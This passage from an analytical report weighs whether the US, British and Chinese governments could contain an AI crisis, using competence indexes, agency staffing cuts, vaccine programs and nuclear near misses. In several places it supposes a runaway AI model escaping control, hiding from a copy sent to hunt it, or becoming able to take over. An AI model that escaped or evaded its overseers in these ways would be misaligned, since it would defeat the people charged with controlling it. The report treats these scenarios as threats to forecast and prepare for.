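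A forecaster who has used the correlation to pull an estimate toward the average shouldn't lower it again because "indexes are unreliable", since the correlation already accounts for that. Two indexes that draw on the same expert surveys also shouldn't be counted as two independent pieces of evidence. The Blavatnik index and the World Bank's indicators share several sources, including a set of expert ratings called the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, so some of their agreement comes from the shared data.

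### Which measure to use for each step

National scores are best as a starting point, which the forecaster then adjusts with evidence about the people who would do the work.

| Step | Best evidence | Use of a national index |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | How long past outbreaks, break-ins or AI incidents took to reach the responsible agency | The detection part of the Global Health Security Index, for outbreaks only |
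| Interpret | How many qualified people the agency could have at work within a day, from audits and budgets | Almost none, because none of these indexes measures AI expertise |
| Decide | Public inquiries that give the time of each warning and decision | Government Effectiveness, heavily discounted |
| Act | Tests of the actual response, and audits of staff and equipment | Government Effectiveness or the delivery part of the Blavatnik index, heavily discounted |
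| Learn | The share of recommendations from the last crisis that officials carried out | Almost none |

For the United States and Britain, published audits and inquiries cover enough of these steps that a national score should rarely change the forecast much. When a recent audit and an index conflict about an agency, the forecaster should usually rely on the audit.

The Chinese government's competence is harder to measure. A forecaster has to rely more on the indexes and on outside studies of how particular agencies handled past outbreaks and accidents. The Blavatnik researchers gave China their lowest grade for data, and officials can keep failures out of the public record. These gaps are a reason to use a wide range of possible competence levels for China, but not to assume that the hidden evidence is bad.

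## Judging whether government competence is falling or rising

A score for a government in 2026 will be out of date if an AI crisis comes in 2030, so a forecaster also has to judge whether competence is rising or falling, and how fast. Many people who have worked in government or study it think competence is falling. Since 2023, however, the American, British and Chinese governments have added some AI expertise, which few of their agencies had before.

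### Cummings on the British state

Dominic Cummings was chief adviser to Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, in 2019 and 2020. In Patel's interview *Dominic Cummings*, from about autumn 2023, he described a government that could do almost nothing quickly. In March 2020, officials told him that protective equipment for hospitals would arrive from China in the summer, because they were shipping it the way they always had, although demand would peak within three or four weeks. The government sent planes instead, but only after the prime minister personally told officials to ignore the usual rules. Cummings thought nobody else could give such an order. If he was right, one person has to make hundreds of urgent decisions in a crisis, and an AI crisis could require several of them within hours.

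He was even harsher about the secret parts of the state. He said the intelligence agencies were extraordinarily good at collecting information but chose their targets badly and were often poor at judging, for example, whether a foreign leader would start a war. He called the state of Britain's nuclear weapons program "absolutely horrific", with safety neglected and tens of billions of pounds of future costs missing from the official accounts. At a 2020 meeting on biosecurity, officials assured him that various dangerous things were impossible or ten years away, but a young scientist he had brought along said he had already done nearly all of them in the laboratory.

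Outsiders can't check most of this, but some of the nuclear problems are public. Prospect's *Is the UK capable of maintaining its nuclear arsenal?* (2022) describes two facilities that were years late. The government had planned to open a new warhead assembly building in 2017, at a cost of £734 million. By 2022 the date had slipped to 2024 and the cost had risen to nearly £2 billion. A plant for making enriched uranium parts, which had reportedly been due in 2016, would not be ready before 2030. These delays are good evidence of bad project management, but they don't show that the weapons are unsafe. They are only weak evidence of decline, because the government had reportedly handed the program to private contractors in the early 1990s after similar delays under the defense ministry.

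Much of Cummings's evidence has the same limitation. He said that every prime minister since Margaret Thatcher had let the news set the government's priorities. This suggests that the British state has handled crises badly for decades, more than that it is getting worse. A forecaster who believes him should start with a lower estimate of British competence, but has little reason to lower it further each year.

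Sam Freedman, who worked closely with Cummings from 2009 to 2013, had already criticized his general view of government in *What Dominic Cummings Gets Wrong* (Freedman 2022). Freedman finds the diagnosis sweeping but not exactly wrong. He objects that Cummings blames foolish people and self-interested institutions without asking why they behave as they do. Freedman argues that if a president scrapped the Pentagon and started again, the new organization would have to recruit from the same small group of experts and would run into the same problems.

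Freedman also defends the rules that Cummings wanted to abolish. He believes Cummings acted in good faith when he overrode procurement rules to get protective equipment, but points out that the rules exist to stop people who act in bad faith. Forecasts need to account for both effects, because the same reform can make one route to catastrophe less likely and another more likely. Letting a prime minister override every department would speed up the response to an engineered epidemic, but it would also remove obstacles for a prime minister who wanted to seize power.

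### Light's count of American failures

The political scientist Paul Light's count of government failures over several decades is better evidence of a trend. He wrote Brookings' *Federal breakdowns are accelerating* during the 2020 election campaign. It defines a breakdown as an event that reveals an administrative failure in how the federal government carried out a law. His examples include the response to Hurricane Katrina, the launch of the Obamacare website and the lax oversight that preceded two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max.

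Light looked for breakdowns in the News Interest Index, a series of surveys in which the Pew Research Center asked Americans how closely they were following particular stories. He picked out the stories that involved a significant federal failure. From 2010 he also added stories himself, using other polls to check that at least 30% of people were following each one very or fairly closely, and he continued after Pew suspended the surveys in 2015.

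He found an average of 1.4 breakdowns a year from 1986 to 2000, and 3.5 a year after that. By presidential term, the rate rose from 1.6 a year in Ronald Reagan's second term to 4.3 in Donald Trump's first. Government Executive's *Biden's Dilemma, Part 7* (2023) extends the count to 2022 and describes it as still climbing.

Failures may also have become easier to see. Light thought that media polarization had almost certainly contributed to the rise, since conservative and liberal channels could each gain viewers by covering failures under presidents from the other side. Pew's news surveys also became more frequent. Robinson's *Two Decades of American News Preferences* reports that Pew had conducted 165 of them since 1986, or about eight a year. Pew Research Center's *Gas Prices, Disasters Top Public's News Interests In 2007* (2007) explains that Pew began asking every week in 2007. A disaster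 on the scale of Katrina would have shown up under either schedule, but a smaller failure was much more likely to get into a weekly survey.

Suppose the government failed four times every year, but the chance that a failure made Light's list rose from 35% to 88%. The list's count would rise from 1.4 a year to 3.5 with no change in how well the government worked. Nobody knows whether the chance rose that much. Comparing 2001–2006 with the 1990s would be a fairer test, because Pew ran its surveys only occasionally in both periods.

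Greater public interest in the news is a less convincing explanation for the rise in recorded failures. Robinson found that an average of 30% of Americans followed major stories very closely in the late 1980s, 23% in the 1990s and 30% again in the early 2000s. Lower interest may have kept some failures off the list in the 1990s, but changes in interest can't explain why the count was higher after 2001 than under Reagan.

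The list also omits successes, and a government that takes on more difficult work can both fail and succeed more often. Because disasters attract the most attention, the list will tend to include a botched hurricane response but miss an agency's gradual loss of its best engineers, which might matter more in an AI crisis.

If government competence has fallen, public trust may have fallen as a result. The Niskanen Center's *State Capacity* (2021) argues that this has happened in the United States. Because trust predicted COVID-19 infection rates better than preparedness scores did, a loss of trust would make an AI-aided epidemic harder to control even if health officials performed as well as before.

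### What the long-run scores show

The World Bank's Government Effectiveness scores for the United States have fallen since 2000. On the older version of the scale, the average is zero and nearly all countries score between −2.5 and 2.5. The United States scored 1.72 in 2000, 1.55 in 2010, 1.45 in 2019 and 1.22 in 2023, according to copies of the scores in HistorySaid's *United States Government Effectiveness 2000s* and *United States Average Government Effectiveness 1996-2025*. Trading Economics' *United States* (2026) gives the same 2023 figure. More than a third of the total fall came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

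Scores fell in other rich countries too. Britain's fell from 1.62 in 2010 to 1.24 in 2022, New Zealand's from 1.81 to 1.34 and Germany's from 1.52 to 1.29, according to the country lists in HistorySaid's *United States* for those two years. Their governments may all have got worse, or the people who rate them may have become gloomier. Poorer countries may also have caught up, which would lower rich countries' scores because the old scale sets the world average at zero every year. A forecaster also shouldn't extend the old series with a 2024 score from the revised one that Jiang and colleagues describe.

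The American score fell by 0.5, or about half a standard deviation, between 2000 and 2023. Even if that decline is real, it would hardly change a forecast. With the correlation of 0.15 suggested earlier for an AI crisis, performance would fall by only 0.075 standard deviations. If each standard deviation is worth ten percentage points, the chance of containing a dangerous event would drop by less than one point. This estimate is rough because it applies a correlation between countries to change within one country.

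The Hanson–Sigman measure of state capacity would be a useful check because it combines expert ratings with harder data such as tax revenue. But its figures end in 2015, before the pandemic and the recent American cuts, and Our World in Data did not expect an update until August 2026.

More recent rankings cover those years but don't go back far. PR Newswire's *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (2026) announced the results of an index that began in 2021 and covers 133 governments. Governments worldwide improved more broadly than in any year since the index began, while Britain fell to 21st and the United States slipped one place to 26th. A change of one place means very little, but the results give reason to doubt that governments everywhere are in decline.

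### American cuts in 2025 and 2026

Changes at single agencies are easier to see. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its staff, after Trump returned to office in January 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, from May 2026, adds that the administration had proposed cutting another quarter. The agency had never replaced its chief AI officer. Other agencies got early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried officials, but CISA did not.

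CISA then began to rebuild. By September 2026, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). The agency was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. It was also finalizing a rule on reporting cyber incidents (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If all 250 start work, they will replace about a quarter of the people who left, and they will need time to learn what their predecessors knew.

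Nobody has measured how much the cuts harmed CISA's work. In August 2026, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to find out, saying that little was known about the effects. Axios notes that some experts had doubted whether CISA protected power grids and water systems effectively even before the cuts. It's unclear from the agency-wide figures what happened to particular teams, such as the handful of people who hunt for threats to industrial control systems. A forecaster should lower the estimate for the cyber route, but by less than a third.

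Other agencies that would respond to an AI crisis have also shrunk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost hundreds of employees to layoffs and voluntary departures. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, announced plans to cut its staff by more than 40% and fold its centers for biosecurity and cyber threats into other parts of the office. The Federal Emergency Management Agency shrank from about 25,800 employees to 23,350 in the first five months of 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office.

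The cuts could help agencies act faster where they removed layers of approval, as someone who shares Cummings's view of bureaucracy might expect. But buyouts let employees choose whether to leave, and those with rare skills usually have the best offers elsewhere. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, an October 2026 commentary in Federal News Network, calls for rebuilding the government's expertise as part of any collective action on AI.

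### Evidence that governments can still do well

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It paid companies to start manufacturing before their trials had finished, so a successful vaccine would be available at once and the government would bear the loss on any that failed. Regulators authorized the first two vaccines that December. Distribution went less well at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year but reached only about three million.

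Cummings also regards Britain's vaccine taskforce as a great success. The prime minister had freed it from the normal rules on hiring and procurement, and the same government that could not share files in Downing Street bought vaccines very effectively. His evidence therefore suggests that British officials and their outside recruits could do excellent work once they had the authority. He complains that the government then more or less closed the taskforce instead of building on it. In August 2025 the US health department likewise canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the first two Covid vaccines authorized in the US had used that technology.

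These programs show what governments can achieve in seven months when leaders care about little else. That is encouraging for a slowly developing AI crisis, and for the later stages of an AI-aided epidemic. It is much less relevant to a runaway model that officials would have to stop on the first day, because both governments first had to create new organizations to do the work.

American intelligence agencies succeeded faster in late 2021, when they concluded from Russian troop movements and other intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The US government shared the warning with allies and made much of it public, though several European governments remained doubtful. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. The accurate warning is a direct counterexample to Cummings's complaint about judging whether a leader would start a war, and it contrasts with the false claims about weapons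 that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The same agencies greatly overestimated the Russian army, and many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. The agencies had also watched Russia for decades and knew what preparations for an invasion look like, whereas nobody has comparable experience of an AI system preparing to escape. The warning did not prevent the war, and the cuts of 2025 may have removed some of the capacity behind it.

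### General decline and growing skill in AI

Governments had very little ability to evaluate advanced AI models at the start of 2023. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute that year, and the United States followed with its own testing center. Both organizations have hired specialists and tested models from leading companies before release, although the American center's fiscal year 2025 budget was far below what Egan and colleagues thought it needed.

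Preparation for emergencies has improved too, at least on paper. Britain checked its preparations more thoroughly in its 2026 National Capabilities Assessment. China added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, and that September Chinese authorities released a revised safety framework that discusses loss of human control.

A forecaster can accept all this and still think that general competence is falling. The forecast depends on which skills each route requires. Suppose that over five years, the chance that officials correctly interpret an alert about a runaway model rises from 30% to 50% because the testing center has grown. Meanwhile, the chance that the rest of the government then acts effectively falls from 80% to 60% because other agencies have lost staff. The chance that both steps succeed still rises from 24% to 30%.

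Now suppose the crisis is an epidemic. Public health laboratories interpret the evidence, and their chance of success stays at 90%. The same decline in the government's ability to act lowers the chance that both steps succeed from 72% to 54%. The same government can therefore become better prepared for loss of control and worse prepared for a biological attack over those five years.

The two kinds of competence also affect each other. The American testing center depends on NIST for laboratories, lawyers and recruiters, so cuts at NIST can slow the center down even if Congress protects the center's own budget. Even very good AI specialists will achieve little if the agency they warn lacks steady leadership. CISA, for example, still had only an acting director in September 2026.

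### AI as an aid to government

AI could also make officials more competent. It could search thousands of incident reports for patterns, help a health department trace an outbreak, or find and repair flaws in the outdated computer systems that auditors complain about. A small agency with very good AI might then do work that once required a much larger one. If so, staff numbers will become a poorer measure of competence, and the 2025 cuts might matter less by 2028 than they did in 2026.

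Governments would have to adopt AI in time. Forethought, an organization that studies how society might handle advanced AI, warned in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US federal government was adopting AI more slowly than private companies. If the gap widens as AI improves, officials could be unable to respond to the dangers AI creates or to oversee companies with much better tools. As a small example, CISA, the agency responsible for helping power companies and banks defend themselves, lacked early access to Mythos and so could not study the new threat as early as some other agencies could.

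Forethought recommended that governments adopt AI steadily rather than as fast as possible, with more technical staff and simpler purchasing rules. Officials who buy systems carelessly could give a flawed or compromised AI access to important decisions, or become dependent on its supplier. But officials who wait too long may have to install unfamiliar systems during a crisis, with no time to test them. Forethought also wanted people outside government to build tools and expertise that officials could call on in an emergency.

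Cummings gives an example of how little AI might help a slow organization. Officials told him about a data project that had taken two and a half years, although the actual work took only eight to twelve weeks. They had spent the rest of the time emailing one another about legal permissions. An AI that did all the technical work instantly would have shortened the project by less than a tenth. To save much more time, the government would have to change who needed to give permission, or let AI handle the legal questions as well.

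Relying on AI could backfire in two ways. First, if an agency uses a model to hunt for a runaway copy of the same model, a single flaw could both disable the runaway copy's safeguards and stop the agency's copy from finding it. Officials would need tools from another developer, or ways of working without AI. Second, if AI takes over work that soldiers, police and civil servants now do, a leader who wants to seize power will need fewer people to cooperate, and fewer people will be in a position to refuse an unlawful order.

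### How much time governments have

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Most government reforms take longer than that. In March 2026, CISA's acting director was planning to hire more than 300 people, and six months later about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance. Given the hiring and clearance delays LawAI described, an outside AI expert who applied in January 2027 might not see the most sensitive evidence until mid-2028. Passing new laws and replacing old computer systems could easily take longer.

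Officials can still take some useful steps within a few months, such as deciding in advance who may order a shutdown, agreeing with cloud companies on whom to call outside office hours, giving agencies access to the latest models and rehearsing a crisis. A forecaster who expects the danger in 2027 or 2028 should pay more attention to whether officials have taken these steps than to whether Congress has approved a larger budget.

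The trend in government competence matters more over a longer period. Ord's median forecast for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, which leaves time for a government to rebuild or ruin an agency. Suppose two forecasters agree that the chance of strong government competence is 20% in 2027–2028, 30% in 2029–2033 and 45% after that, and disagree only about when a dangerous AI event would happen, if one happens at all.

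| When the event happens | Chance of strong competence | Early forecaster's probability | Late forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| After 2033 | 45% | 20% | 70% |
| Average chance of strong competence | | 28% | 39.5% |

The forecaster who expects catastrophe later gives governments a better chance only because they would have longer to improve. If both forecasters expected government competence to decline, the one who expects catastrophe sooner would be more hopeful.

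Even if AI that can do research arrives early, a catastrophe could come years later, since the AI might take that long to become dangerous, and Kapoor and colleagues expect slow institutions to delay many of its effects.

| Claim | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The British and American governments have serious weaknesses in crises | Cummings's account, British weapons projects and both countries' pandemic records | High |
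| General American competence has fallen since 2000 | Light's count and the World Bank scores | Low to moderate, because visibility and changing opinions could explain much of both |
| General British competence has fallen | World Bank scores; Cummings mostly describes long-standing problems | Low |
| CISA is less capable than it was in 2024 | Nearly 1,000 departures, with about 250 recruits awaiting clearance in September 2026 | Moderate, because nobody has measured the effect on its work |
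| Governments can still perform very well when leaders make a task their priority | The American and British vaccine programs | High for tasks that take months, low for those that take hours |
| The United States and Britain have more skill in AI than in early 2023 | New testing bodies that examine leading models | High, though they started from very little |
| China is better prepared for an AI emergency than in 2024 | Its national emergency plan and revised safety framework | Moderate for planning, low for performance |
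| AI will make governments more competent before the danger arrives | Forethought's argument and plausible uses, but few results in a crisis | Low |
| Slow reforms will come too late if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 | The time it takes to recruit and clear staff | High |

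## Learning from nuclear and other near misses

No government has a long record of handling AI emergencies, but several have handled nuclear weapons and dangerous germs for decades and have sometimes come close to disaster. A near miss is an event that could have become a catastrophe but did not, because of skill, design or luck. Skill means people made good decisions under pressure. Design means rules or equipment would have prevented the disaster even if people had decided badly. If neither explains the good outcome, it was luck and is not evidence of competence.

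A single good outcome is weak evidence of government competence. Suppose a competent government would get through 95% of dangerous incidents safely and a less competent one 80%. A forecaster who starts at even odds between the two should put the chance that the government is the competent one at 54% after one good outcome and 85% after ten independent ones. The details of an incident are usually stronger evidence. A near miss also requires something to go wrong first, so one event can lower a forecaster's estimate of how well a government prevents trouble and raise the estimate of how well it recovers.

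### Four near misses

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even", according to *The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both leaders showed skill in ending the crisis, but much less in the decisions that led to it.

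Leaders also had less control over the Cuban missile crisis than they thought. On October 27, 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues from the London think tank Chatham House, explains that Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but nobody had told the submarine commanders. B-59 was carrying nuclear torpedoes and could not contact Moscow. Its captain thought that war might already have started and wanted to fire. On the other three submarines in the group, the captain and the political officer could together have authorized a launch. On B-59 a third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, also had to agree, and he persuaded the captain to wait for orders.

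Arkhipov showed skill in staying calm, and the rule requiring his agreement to fire was a deliberate safeguard, but he was on that submarine by luck. As the group's chief of staff, he could have sailed on any of the four. Witnesses disagree, however, about how close the crew came to firing. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites the submarine's communications officer, who said that Arkhipov helped calm the captain but that the crew never came close to launching deliberately.

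The same day, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights had made it hard to navigate by the stars. Commanders had put the country on high alert, so the American fighters that took off from Alaska carried nuclear missiles instead of ordinary ones. This removed a safeguard when it was most needed, because each fighter's only pilot could physically fire without anyone's permission.

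The best-known false alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) accepts that Petrov's report helped but considers it extremely unlikely that the alarm would have led to catastrophe without him, although many people credit him with saving the world. The computers had apparently already sent the alarm to the General Staff. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the country's leaders had sent a preliminary command. Even then, the procedure was to wait for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

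Design therefore mattered more than Petrov did, but he did show skill. He reasoned that an American attack would involve far more than a few missiles, and he knew that the warning system was unreliable. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that he spent most of his time improving the system's software, and that the system had entered service before it was fully ready. An officer less familiar with the system might have trusted its warning.

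In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. They thought all twelve were unarmed, but six had nuclear warheads. The plane stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. It then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it stood for hours before anyone noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew they were missing. The airmen who took the missiles from storage, moved them and loaded them had all failed to check them properly. The navigator inspected only the side of the plane with the unarmed missiles.

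If each of five checks misses a mistake one time in ten, and the checks are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times. But if a whole unit has become so careless that each check misses half the time, all five will miss it once in 32 times. This is a common-cause failure, in which one weakness makes several safeguards fail together. The warheads' design still made a nuclear explosion very unlikely, because nobody had armed them. But it was luck that the plane didn't crash and that no thief learned what was on it.

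Laboratories have had near misses too. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, caught smallpox, which had last spread naturally in Somalia ten months earlier. She worked above a laboratory that studied the virus, but investigators never established for certain how it reached her. Doctors took nearly two weeks to recognize the disease because they no longer expected to see it. Health officials then traced her contacts, and vaccinated and isolated hundreds of people. Parker died and her mother caught a mild case, but nobody else was infected.

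The laboratory's safeguards probably failed. The health officials did very well, but they had a proven vaccine and doctors who remembered the disease. A forecaster can count the response as good evidence about tracing a known disease, but officials facing a new AI-designed pathogen would have neither advantage.

### Can good management prevent accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and so "tightly coupled" that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complicated. The political scientist Paul Bracken, quoted by the American arms control group Council for a Livable World, similarly described how a disturbance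 in one part of the American and Soviet warning systems could be "amplified throughout the entire system".

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organizations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers. In what became known as high reliability theory, they attributed this record to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and junior staff with the authority to stop an operation.

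Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered it a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found many dangerous incidents in the records and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. In 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear for an intruder and raised the alarm. The wrong siren sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and nuclear-armed planes headed for the runway before someone corrected the mistake. Sagan also thought organizations learned poorly because people hid their errors to protect themselves and their units.

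Two incidents that Baum and colleagues list give some support to each theory. In November 1961 American commanders lost contact with both the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland and the headquarters that tracked missile attacks. One failed telephone switch in Colorado had cut both lines, because the phone company had not built the backup circuits it had promised. Bomber crews prepared to take off, but an American bomber flying over Greenland, which served as an extra safeguard, contacted the radar station. In January 1968, however, a nuclear-armed bomber crashed near the same radar. If the alarm system there had malfunctioned, it could have reported a nuclear explosion, and the accident might have looked like a Soviet attack.

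A forecaster can believe that accidents are inevitable in the long run and still expect a well-run agency to have far fewer than a badly run one, because Perrow's theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen and high reliability theory doesn't rule them out. The theories differ on how much good management helps, which nobody has measured. The Minot case suggests checking whether an agency's safeguards depend on the same people, equipment or assumptions before giving it credit for having several.

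### How close the world came to nuclear war

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they believed someone had nearly used nuclear weapons. They concluded that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had several times prevented disaster by departing from procedure. The French security analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents, but found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had, with rare exceptions, been prudent, and that none of the incidents had come very close to catastrophe. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests that the world has arguably faced no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

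The Soviet evidence mostly favors Tertrais. Besides the 1983 alarm, Podvig discusses a scientific rocket launched from Norway in 1995 that Russian radar operators noticed but could not identify. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to his commanders. Podvig found no disinterested source who confirmed this, but he did find some evidence that on the day after the launch somebody had merely shown Yeltsin how the briefcase worked. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centers an order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognized the mistake and ignored the order.

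It is harder to credit prudence for the outcome of some American accidents. A bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. On one bomb, five of the six safety devices failed, according to Baum and colleagues. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* describes several bomber accidents of this period in which at least some safety systems worked. An engineer could reasonably call that successful design, but one working safeguard out of six leaves little room for error.

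Tertrais and Lewis et al. partly answer different questions. Tertrais looked at whether officials behaved responsibly, and Lewis et al. looked at how much depended on their doing so. A system staffed by careful people can still be dangerous if it needs one of them to be in the right place. Tertrais's view fits the 1983 alarm better, while the events of 1962 are closer to what Lewis et al. describe. Inter Press Service (2026) reports that researchers and officials were still discussing the lessons of such cases at a meeting during the May 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

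### Calculating a risk from incidents without a war

Baum and colleagues compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars. One of the 60 is the Second World War, which did become one, so 59 ended without nuclear war. The simplest way to turn that record into a probability is to assume that every incident had the same unknown chance $p$ of leading to war, and that the incidents were independent. The forecaster starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After $n$ incidents without a war, the average estimate for the next incident and the value that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below are

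$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{upper bound}=1-0.05^{1/(n+1)}$$

For 60 incidents without a war, the mean is 1 in 62, or 1.6%, and the upper bound is about 4.8%. With the correct count of 59, the mean is 1 in 61, which is still 1.6%, and the upper bound is 4.9%. Correcting the count barely changes the estimates, but other assumptions affect them a lot. The last column of the table is the mean multiplied by the average number of incidents a year over the 72 years the list covers.

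| What counts as an incident | Number without war | Mean chance per incident | 95% upper bound | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry except the Second World War | 59 | 1.6% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| The same, but with the six entries connected to the 1962 crisis merged into one | 54 | 1.8% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Only the ten most dangerous, if the rest posed no real threat | 10 | 8.3% | 24% | 1.2% |
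| Every entry, plus as many again that nobody recorded | 118 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

The estimated chance of nuclear war per incident varies tenfold, but the chance per year barely changes because it is based almost entirely on the 72 years that passed without another nuclear war. Counting near misses adds almost nothing to the annual estimate. To learn more from them, a forecaster has to judge how close each one came to war.

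The incidents on the list range in severity from the Cuban missile crisis to an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate how close each incident came to war, because experts disagree and any figures would involve considerable guesswork. Spencer Graves proposes guessing anyway the chance that a repeat of each incident would lead to war. He argues that someone who refuses to guess is in practice treating the chance as negligible.

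Suppose a forecaster gives five of the 59 incidents a 10% chance of leading to war, fifteen a 1% chance and the other 39 a 0.1% chance. The average is then 1.2%, close to the result of the simple calculation, but the five worst incidents account for almost three quarters of the total risk. If the incidents were independent, the chance of getting through all 59 without a war would have been about 49%. Most of the forecaster's effort should therefore go into studying those five, since finding another dozen minor false alarms would add very little to the total.

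Carl Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated that the chance of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years had been greater than 50%. He considered crises, accidents and misperceptions, and conventional wars turning nuclear. His estimate is compatible with a risk of 1.6% per incident, because under the simple calculation there would be about an even chance that at least one of another 59 similar incidents led to war.

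Missing records are a bigger problem for comparing countries. Baum and colleagues probably found a larger share of American incidents than of other countries', because the United States is relatively open, so a long list of American accidents may reflect good archives more than careless officers. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) found little public information about how often alarms reached senior American officials or their Soviet and Russian equivalents.

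The incidents are also less independent than the table implies, even with those of 1962 merged. Many ended well for the same few reasons, such as leaders' fear of nuclear war and officers' distrust of their own warning systems. If those attitudes changed, the whole record would become a less reliable guide to the future.

The estimate also depends on the prior. The uniform prior gives the first incident a 50% chance of starting a war, which is far too high for most of the events on the list. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values of $p$ near 0% and 100%. It halves the mean for 59 incidents, to 0.8%.

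An AI forecast should not use any of these figures as the chance that a government will fail to contain an incident. Many of the incidents would have ended peacefully whatever officials did, so a 1.6% risk of war does not mean that officials were 98.4% competent.

### Counting only the disasters that people survived

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it. People can look back only on histories they survived, which may make the past seem safer than it was. Statisticians call this an observation selection effect. Baum and colleagues think that accounting for it suggests a higher risk of nuclear war than the historical record alone does.

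Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of the Cold War ending in nuclear war was equally likely to have been 10% or 90%. Since no war happened, the forecaster would ordinarily raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 90%. But if a war would have killed everyone, anyone alive afterward would have seen no war in either case. A forecaster who fully corrects for this learns nothing from the absence of war and stays at 50%.

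One objection is that the correction is usually much smaller, because a nuclear war would probably not have killed everyone. If a war had left half as many people to ask the question, a forecaster who weights each history by its number of survivors would get 84%, not far below the uncorrected 90%.

Other critics reject the correction itself. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen and survives. The prisoner could not have observed their own death, but still has excellent reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival is some evidence that the danger was low, even though only survivors can consider it. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. A forecaster can calculate the risk with and without the correction and report how much the answer changes.

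The problem doesn't affect smaller failures. If the Minot bomber had crashed or smallpox had spread through Birmingham, plenty of people would have survived to record it. Agencies' ordinary accidents are therefore more reliable evidence of their competence than the absence of a world-ending accident.

### How slowly institutions learned

Near misses can make people more careless. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. People rated a manager whose spacecraft had a serious flaw and survived only by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who read that earlier missions had come through similar conditions were more willing to take the risk than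 those who didn't, even though both groups got the same information about the chance of failure.

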